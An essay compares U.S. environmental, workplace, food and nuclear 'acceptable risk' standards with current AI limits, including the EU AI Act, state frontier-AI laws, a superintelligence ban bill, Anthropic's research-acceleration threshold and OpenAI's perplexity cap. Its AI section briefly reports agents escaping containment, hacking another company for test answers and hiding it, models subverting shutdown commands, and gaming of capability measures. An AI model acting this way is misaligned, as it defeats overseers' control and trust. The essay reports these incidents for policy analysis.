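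Ozone and fine particles have no known safe level. A lower court faulted EPA for not explaining "how much is too much", but the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress did not have to supply an exact criterion. The Court read "requisite" to mean "sufficient, but not more than necessary". That is hardly more precise than "adequate", but EPA must turn it into a published number, such as the current annual limit of 9 micrograms of fine particles, or soot, per cubic meter of air.

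Publishing a number doesn't show why EPA chose it. If soot does some harm at every concentration, EPA needs a reason to stop at 9 rather than 8, and it usually says that the health evidence is less certain at lower levels. But the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, filed in August 2026 for 25 states, points out that compliance costs also rise as the limit falls. An official worried about weak evidence and one worried about expense could therefore choose the same number and give the same explanation. EPA also knows roughly what each option would cost, because White House review requires an estimate. The agency says it ignores that estimate when setting the limit.

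Scalia wrote in a footnote that a court should strike down the limit if challengers could prove that EPA had secretly considered cost, but that suspecting it was no reason to change the law. UCS was left in a similar position in 1989, when it could challenge hidden cost considerations but had little prospect of finding evidence of them.

### The 2011 ozone decision

President Obama supplied some of that evidence in 2011. EPA had set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion in 2008, although its scientific advisers had recommended 60 to 70. The Obama administration began reconsidering it in 2009, and by the summer of 2011 EPA Administrator Lisa Jackson was ready to lower the limit to 70. EPA estimated this would cost about $19 billion to $25 billion a year by 2020.

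On September 2, President Obama asked Jackson to withdraw the new limit. He cited the importance of reducing "regulatory burdens and regulatory uncertainty" while the economy recovered. That same day, Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote to Jackson that the law did not require her to act then and that the next regular review was due in 2013.

EPA adopted the limit of 70 in October 2015. Concern about the economy had apparently delayed it by four years. This is good evidence that cost affected the timing of a health standard, but weaker evidence that it affected the level, since EPA eventually chose the number Jackson had wanted. The White House also didn't have to claim that 75 was safe, because it could point out that early revision was optional. Similarly, the NRC can leave a safety question unexamined without finding that a plant is adequately protected.

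The law also let critics of the old limit challenge it in court. Jackson had called the 2008 limit legally indefensible, but in 2013 the D.C. Circuit upheld the part that protected public health, after examining EPA's reasons for not choosing a stricter limit.

### The soot dispute in 2026

EPA reviewed the soot limit in 2020 and kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. In 2024, under a new administration and with newer studies, it lowered the limit to 9. Neither administration was allowed to consider cost. The new studies may explain the change, but the two administrations may also have differed on how much uncertainty to tolerate.

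After President Trump returned to office, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit in November 2025 to strike down the agency's own limit of 9, which would have spared it from repealing the limit through a new rulemaking. EPA argued that its previous leaders had acted unreasonably by ignoring the cost to businesses (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot pollution*). The court unanimously refused on June 26, 2026. It held that EPA may not consider cost when revising a limit, just as it may not when first setting one (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

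The 25 states and a business coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. The states distinguish between choosing a limit and choosing to revise one before the regular five-year review. The Act allows revisions "as may be appropriate", and the states argue that "appropriate" makes cost relevant, as it did in *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

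The states have a reasonable textual argument, because the Act uses different words for the two decisions. If they won, EPA could openly give the kind of reason President Obama gave in 2011. It could also keep a limit it believed was too weak until the next review because a stricter one would be expensive.

Another dispute is over when the 2024 limit will start to affect polluters. EPA had two years to identify the areas that failed to meet it, but had not done so by April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). States must write cleanup plans for those areas once EPA identifies them, so the delay postpones much of the expense. Health and environmental groups sued, and a federal court ordered EPA to finish by February 6, 2027. The NRC has no comparable deadline for reconsidering what adequate protection requires.

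### Vinyl chloride and the two-step test

In the 1970s the Clean Air Act required EPA to limit hazardous emissions to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety". One such emission was vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics that causes a rare liver cancer. Scientists could not identify a safe dose, so environmental groups argued that the limit had to be zero. EPA calculated that applying this reasoning to every pollutant without an identified safe dose would end steelmaking, oil refining, and the generation of electricity from coal or nuclear fuel.

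In 1976 EPA instead told factories to use the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 percent. It had estimated that uncontrolled emissions caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near the plants. The rule would therefore leave:

20 cancers per year × 0.05 = up to 1 cancer per year

EPA did not say whether this was acceptable. After an environmental group sued, EPA proposed tighter limits in 1977, took no final action for more than seven years, and withdrew the proposal in 1985, partly because it considered some of the costs "unreasonable".

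In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected both the demand for zero emissions and EPA's method for setting limits. When a judge asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, EPA's lawyer had said the agency could set the limit at 99 if going lower would cost far too much for the benefit. Judge Robert Bork, writing for the court, concluded that EPA had put technology ahead of health.

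Bork required two steps. EPA first had to decide, without considering cost, what level was "safe", meaning that the remaining risk was acceptable. It could then set a stricter limit to allow for scientific uncertainty, and at this step it could consider cost and technology. The court did not prescribe a number or a method for either step. Judges Mikva and Williams, who disagreed about the NRC the following month, both heard this case, and neither wrote separately.

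The two steps closely resemble the NRC's two tiers, but EPA had to take both steps each time it set a limit. It therefore had to state what it considered safe before it discussed cost, which helps critics. The NRC can reject a backfit under the cost test without stating what it considers safe.

EPA attached numbers to the two steps in 1989, in a rule on benzene emissions from factories. It would presume that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost into account. The NRC's cancer objective, converted to a lifetime risk, is similar to the first figure:

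0.000002 per year × 70 years = 0.00014, or 1.4 in 10,000

The NRC's objective and EPA's figure are not strictly comparable, because the NRC's concerns the average person within ten miles of a plant. But EPA has for decades used its figure as a presumption that other evidence can overcome. This suggests that a regulator can publish a number for acceptable risk without treating it as decisive in every case.

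In 1990 Congress kept EPA's two-step approach but moved it to a later stage. EPA had set limits for only seven hazardous pollutants in 20 years, and a common explanation is that officials were reluctant to list a chemical when the law might require them to ban its emissions. Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to first set limits based on what the cleaner plants in each industry had achieved, then check whether the remaining risk was too high.

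People still argue over the risk estimates. In 2016 EPA concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment, was a much stronger carcinogen than it had thought. In 2020 the Texas environmental agency published an estimate of the gas's potency that was less than a thousandth of EPA's. Regulators who accept the same risk limit of 1 in 10,000 could therefore disagree about whether a plant meets it.

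### Benzene at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, faced a similar problem when it lowered the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1 in 1978. Benzene causes leukemia. OSHA's policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest feasible limit. It did not estimate how many workers the change would save.

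The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The majority did not agree on a rationale, but a plurality led by Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a "significant risk" of harm, and that OSHA had to find such a risk before it could regulate.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor to be significant. These examples differ by a factor of a million and compare a single drink with repeated exposure, so they leave most difficult cases unresolved. Stevens said he did not want to put OSHA in a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA has since treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working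 lifetime as clearly significant.

OSHA's standard only partly excludes cost. The law requires the agency to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and feasibility includes whether an industry can afford the controls. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not also have to show that the benefits justified the costs.

OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with risk estimates. It calculated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that the new limit would reduce this to 10. The remaining risk was still ten times Stevens's example of a significant one, but OSHA stopped at 1 because it did not think industry could feasibly go lower. Feasibility therefore determined how much protection workers got once OSHA had met the significant-risk test for acting at all.

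The test has also made it harder for OSHA to regulate many chemicals at once. In 1989 the agency issued a single rule covering 428 substances, with new or stricter limits for 376 of them. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992, largely because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Many of OSHA's limits still date from the early 1970s. Because employers can demand a careful justification for every new limit, workers remain exposed under the old ones until OSHA provides it.

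### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause avoids the question of how much risk is acceptable. Since 1958 it has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a matching ban for color additives in 1960.

In the 1980s the FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals because it estimated that the lifetime risk to users was at most 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. If all 240 million Americans had used them, the expected number of cancers would have been:

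Orange No. 17: 240 million ÷ 19 billion = about 0.01

Red No. 19: 240 million ÷ 9 million = about 27

The D.C. Circuit struck down both approvals in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). Judge Williams, who two months earlier had wanted the NRC to have more flexibility, wrote the opinion. He accepted that the risks were tiny but found that Congress had chosen an absolute rule for color additives. Congress might have wanted such a rule because an agency can call very different risks trivial, as the FDA did here with two risks whose estimates differed by a factor of about 2,000.

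The ban has left little room for hidden cost considerations, because once the FDA finds that an additive causes cancer, the price of replacing it is irrelevant. But the FDA still has to make that finding and decide what counts as the additive. It has approved dyes containing cancer-causing impurities, reasoning that each dye as a whole did not cause cancer, and a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1984.

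The FDA has also been slow to apply the ban. It ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 because the dye caused cancer in male rats. It did not revoke the dye's approval for food until January 2025, after advocacy groups petitioned. Even then, the FDA said the dye caused cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in humans.

In 1977, the FDA proposed banning saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Congress blocked the ban that year and required a warning label instead.

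### What Congress did about pesticides

The Delaney clause applied to pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, while EPA could weigh benefits when it set limits for raw food. A residue could therefore be legal on a tomato but illegal in ketchup. The clause could also keep out a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk while farmers continued to use an older, more dangerous one. EPA tried to allow negligible risks in 1988, but a federal appeals court rejected this in 1992.

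The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause. EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposure to a pesticide through food, water and household use. It generally treats a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in a million as negligible. It must also add a tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data support a different one.

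Congress made a narrow exception for cost. EPA may continue to allow some existing residues that exceed the ordinary cancer standard if losing the pesticide would seriously disrupt the food supply or expose consumers to a greater health risk. Even then, the lifetime risk cannot exceed twice what the standard allows. An official who thinks a pesticide is too valuable to lose can therefore say so openly, and critics can check whether the exception stays within its limit.

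Disputes about individual pesticides continued under the new standard. Advocacy groups petitioned EPA in 2007 to ban food uses of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide linked to harm to children's brains. A federal appeals court ordered EPA to act in 2021, and the agency ended the insecticide's use on food crops that year. Another appeals court overturned that decision in 2023 because EPA had not properly considered allowing some uses to continue. The parties argued about evidence and delay, since the law already barred EPA from accepting harm to children in exchange for cheaper crops.

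### Which features reduced the disputes

The flat ban did the most to keep cost out of individual decisions, but it worked well only for products people could easily do without, such as Orange No. 17. Saccharin and pesticides had more defenders, and Congress changed the law for them. A flat ban on the risk of reactor accidents would be closer to the pesticide case, because no reactor has zero risk and closing them all would be very expensive.

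Numbers helped people see what a regulator had decided. They helped much less in settling whether a particular factory or chemical met the standard, as the ethylene oxide estimates show. Even with numbers, officials still delayed a stricter limit because of its cost.

Adding a second tier made strict standards easier to use. EPA regulated few hazardous pollutants while it feared that the law might require zero emissions. The two-step test removed that fear, but it also created a boundary for people to dispute. The NRC would probably face similar disputes even if it followed EPA's procedure exactly.

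The effect of a duty to give reasons depends on whether it covers inaction as well as new requirements. OSHA must justify each new limit but can leave an old one alone for decades, and the NRC's backfit rule similarly favors inaction. The air quality law is more balanced because EPA must review its limits every five years and defend a decision to keep them. Critics still suspect that cost influences the result, but they can challenge EPA's decision. The NRC could regularly review its adequate protection requirements and put any refusal to change them in writing, without setting a numerical threshold or asking Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act.

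## Have existing AI limits already produced the same disputes?

People already argue about AI limits much as they argue about adequate protection. Most often they complain that nobody has said where a limit lies, or that a company was slow to admit reaching one. They seldom complain that officials apply a limit too freely, mainly because developers usually decide whether their own models have reached it. The exception is critics' complaint that a bill in Congress would outlaw AI systems already in use.

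No AI rule matches section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, though a few European bans come close. In the table, "applying the label" means finding that a system has crossed the limit.

| Limit | Who decides whether a system crosses it | Can cost or competition count? | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses of AI | National authorities and courts | No exception for either | Line undefined |
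| EU ban on "nudification" | EU and national authorities, and courts | Perhaps, through the word "reasonable" | Line undefined |
| EU code of practice | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | The developer writes its own criteria | Line undefined |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, whom the state can sue | The developer writes its own thresholds | Label withheld |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | The developer, whom the state could sue | Probably, through the word "unreasonable" | Line undefined |
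| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Presumably a new federal regulator | No | Label overused |
| Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research | Anthropic | Not in the trigger, but in the response | Label withheld |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Not specified | Competition is a reason for sharing the limits | Line undefined |

### Europe's outright bans

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including scoring people on their social behavior, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and using AI to read emotions at work or school. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

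Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices, with no exception for a product that would be expensive to give up. But the ban covers only practices that fit its definitions, and some of those are loose. Manipulative AI is illegal only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", which the Act doesn't quantify. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published long guidelines in February 2025 to explain such terms.

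The guidelines do rule out one way that cost could have justified an exemption from the emotion-reading ban. The ban has an exception for "medical or safety reasons", but the Commission interprets safety as the protection of life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to catch workers stealing stock.

Live facial recognition was more contentious. The European Parliament wanted to ban all police use of it in public places, but national governments won exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Civil liberties groups objected that a ban with these exceptions would legitimize the technology. Their objection resembles the complaint that the NRC withholds the "adequate protection" label, except that the competing interest was public security rather than cost.

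### How much prevention is reasonable?

The newest ban covers AI that makes sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed on the ban after an outcry over pictures made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The ban added three provisions to Article 5, and they began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

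Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations, called it an "outright ban" in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. That description fits the part aimed at systems whose purpose is to make such images. But a ban limited to those systems would have missed Grok, the general chatbot that caused the outcry. Another part therefore covers any system put on the EU market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent the images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

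"Reasonable" makes this part much less absolute. Suppose that people ask a popular image generator for forbidden pictures 10 million times a year, and its filter stops 99.9 percent of the requests:

10,000,000 requests × 0.001 = 10,000 images per year

A filter that stopped 99.99 percent would let through 1,000, but it might cost far more to run and refuse many innocent requests for medical or artistic images. A regulator deciding whether the first filter was good enough could hardly avoid considering what the second would involve. The NRC ran into a similar difficulty when it asked what attack a private guard force could reasonably be expected to resist.

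The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If they judge the same filter differently, a court may have to decide what "reasonable" means.

Cost did openly influence the rest of the amendment that introduced the ban. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the package as part of an effort to make European business more competitive. The package gave companies up to 16 more months to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Lawmakers thus treated the burden on business as a reason to delay those duties, while also adding a prohibition. The D.C. Circuit divided the Atomic Energy Act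 in roughly the same way in 1987.

### Developers who define acceptable risk

The AI Act also requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice showing how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

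The code has something very similar in form to the NRC's lower tier. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must act, for instance by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

The company also decides what "acceptable" means. It must define measurable tiers of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests. It has to justify these choices to the AI Office, which can question them and ultimately seek a fine under the Act. But the words "determined to be acceptable" don't stop a company from setting its tiers so that the model it already planned to sell would pass. An outsider who suspected this would, much like UCS in 1988, have a conclusion to read but no independent standard to compare it with.

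California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, leaves even more to the developer. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework explaining how it sets thresholds and responds to them, but the law doesn't prohibit a company from creating a catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

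A company can therefore break the law by ignoring its own threshold, but not by choosing a lenient one. This gives it a reason to write its promises vaguely, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity capability. The group argued that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, which OpenAI hadn't put in place.

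OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of withholding a label it was obliged to apply, but the charge was hard to settle because OpenAI had written an unclear rule and was the first to interpret it.

### The test that New York removed

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger limit, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The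 amendments replaced the prohibition with duties that are much closer to California's and apply from January 1, 2027.

The original test may have taken cost into account. "Unreasonable risk" sounds like the NRC's "undue risk", but American courts have often judged whether a risk is unreasonable partly by what it would cost to avoid. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also used the phrase "unreasonable risk". In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the asbestos ban that the Environmental Protection Agency had issued under that law, largely because the agency hadn't properly compared the ban's costs and benefits with those of milder measures. Congress amended the law in 2016 so that the agency now decides whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors".

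New York's legislators included no such instruction. If their prohibition had survived, a developer could have argued that releasing a dangerous model was reasonable because the only effective safeguard would have made the model useless. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a similar "unreasonable risk" test, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The two largest attempts at a state floor therefore failed before a court could decide whether the floor excluded cost.

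### A ban that might catch today's systems

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Penalties would be comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

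The ban would leave no room to weigh cost, so its definitions would matter a great deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

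These words leave out whose performance a model is measured against. A model could match an average adult in law, chemistry and programming while falling well short of the best specialists. Under a strict reading, the bill would ban that model, although few researchers would call it superintelligent. The phrase "easily be modified" is also uncertain, because developers often find new abilities in a model months after training it.

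The bill also covers systems with "precursor" traits, which its sponsors regard as steps toward superintelligence. Gizmodo reports that Sanders's office gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a dangerous ability the bill would outlaw. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI systems that people already use.

The sponsors' own evidence suggests that the objection has some force. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that act on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents then hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). These were existing systems, and evading containment is close to evading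 shutdown.

Sanders could answer that this is why Congress should act. If a current model can subvert a shutdown command, the ban may cover it by design rather than through a drafting error. The better criticism is that many models will occasionally subvert such commands under contrived test conditions, so a sound definition would have to specify how often, and under what conditions, a model must do so to fall under the ban. Nuclear plant owners make a related complaint when they argue that the NRC could call almost any hazard a matter of adequate protection. Here, though, legislators would be overusing the label through a definition, before any official had looked at a particular system.

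### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out what the company will do as its models become more capable. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models improve faster than people can check them. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways Anthropic could reach it. The company could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or it could "observe or expect" its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

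In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

The nonprofit evaluator METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. One of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, 1.5 percent below the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed it by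 July.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in a technical report on its newest model that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

The August report is the closest AI counterpart to the charge that the NRC withholds its label, but the evidence about motive is much weaker. At Davis-Besse, officials told investigators that they had considered the owner's business case, and nobody has produced a comparable statement from Anthropic. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because crossing the threshold brings extra work and unwelcome attention, but rapid progress might appeal to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its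 S-1*, interprets the filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the company's business plan. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose a risk that it privately considers plausible.

The number helped outsiders see what was in dispute but didn't settle it, because researchers could interpret the same data as slightly below or slightly above two. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its investigation, concluded from METR's October assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

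Letting the company act on what it expects is sensible, because a threshold based only on observation would detect acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had failed in the past to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. But the company didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Without a time horizon, the meaning of "expect" is unclear, because a company whose progress is steadily accelerating can expect to reach double the old pace eventually.

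Outsiders can't check the forecast either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if fast progress is itself the danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on Anthropic's judgment and on METR's, which METR cannot fully explain.

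Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner describes the company's plans to record critical development work, strengthen security, test models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports for outside review. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### What happens when rivals don't keep the limit

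Other developers have reserved a similar freedom. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

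Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, though a footnote allowed it to lower those safeguards if a rival was creating a serious risk anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the company's October prospectus, in which Anthropic supports slowing the most advanced development only if other companies do so too.

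These clauses openly allow companies to consider competition, which the NRC may not do when it sets the minimum. The companies defend them by arguing that one developer's restraint protects nobody if the danger comes from somewhere else.

How good that argument is depends on the danger. Suppose a terrorist wants help making a pathogen, and a rival's model already gives it freely. A second careless model adds little, because the terrorist needs only one. But suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, and each careless developer has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With one such developer the risk is 2 percent. With two it is:

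1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 0.0396, or about 4 percent

The second developer has nearly doubled the danger, and the first developer's conduct doesn't excuse it. The risks of reactor accidents add up in the same way, so the NRC would never let an Ohio plant skip a repair just because a Pennsylvania plant had skipped it. A clause that treats both dangers alike gives a company more freedom than the argument justifies.

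The clauses also weaken California's law. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, so a company that relaxes its safeguards under a clause in that framework may still be complying. The company that would benefit from the clause must first decide that a rival's safeguards are inadequate.

There is evidence that companies sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage to limit their AI. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company now cites the need to protect cautious developers as a reason for shared rules.

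### A limit measured by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep humanity in control. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

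Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely next words has a perplexity of 8. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss:

loss = ln(8) = 2.08

Lower values mean better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him arguing that developers needed a common measure urgently enough to justify giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

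A shared number would be better than "acceptable" or "unreasonable", but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. Constantin notes that they also named no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition may be harder to define than the number, and a developer eager to continue would have an interest in concluding that it could monitor its models well enough.

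Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures. His main objection is that developers measure loss after "pretraining", the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practices tasks and gets feedback, can greatly improve its abilities without changing that measurement.

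The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his examples, all OpenAI models, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly because that text contains the letter, so it could pass as a weak model. The three still consider perplexity harder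 to game than a written argument that a model is safe, and think a limit on it would do some good alongside other measures.

Finally, he objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If he's right, obeying the limit could lead a developer to build a more dangerous model.

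In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap would leave untouched. He compared models of equal perplexity whose parameters anyone can download. Their capabilities had improved about 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. A cap might therefore halve the pace of progress at most. He warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap led those companies to put more effort into other methods.

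Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining. The two companies' scientists disagree less about whether to have a limit than about what to measure. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's factor of two shows that this speedup can be just as hard to judge when a company is close to the threshold.

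### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The NRC must find that a reactor provides adequate protection before its owner can operate it. Most AI developers don't need comparable permission to release a model, so no official has made a finding that a later order would contradict. A company's reluctance to revise its own published assessment is a closer parallel to the NRC's reluctance to admit that a licensed plant was never safe enough.

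American AI law also has no equivalent of the backfit rule's cost test. An NRC engineer who invokes adequate protection avoids a demanding analysis, but California's attorney general would have no such analysis to avoid by finding that a model posed a catastrophic risk. Critics can hardly accuse officials of using a label to avoid cost-benefit review until some law requires that review. For now, complaints of overuse are mostly about how broadly legislators write bans.

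Engineers also know much more about reactors than developers know about AI models. They have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and a plant's design changes slowly. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and the next model may have abilities that nobody has tested for. Risk estimates for an old plant can still be badly wrong, but the plant they cover will still be running next year.

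That fast turnover makes some repairs cheaper, because a developer can often build a new safeguard into its next model instead of rebuilding the old one. But it doesn't help with a model the developer has already published for anyone to download. The NRC can order a backfit at every American reactor because it knows where they all are and who owns them, but nobody can order one for every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

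## Could an AI floor be designed to avoid these disputes?

No design would avoid all of these disputes, but a legislature could choose which one to have. Officials find it harder to skew a test result than an opinion, though people will then argue about the test. With a list of bans, no one has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but someone still has to decide whether a particular model falls under one.

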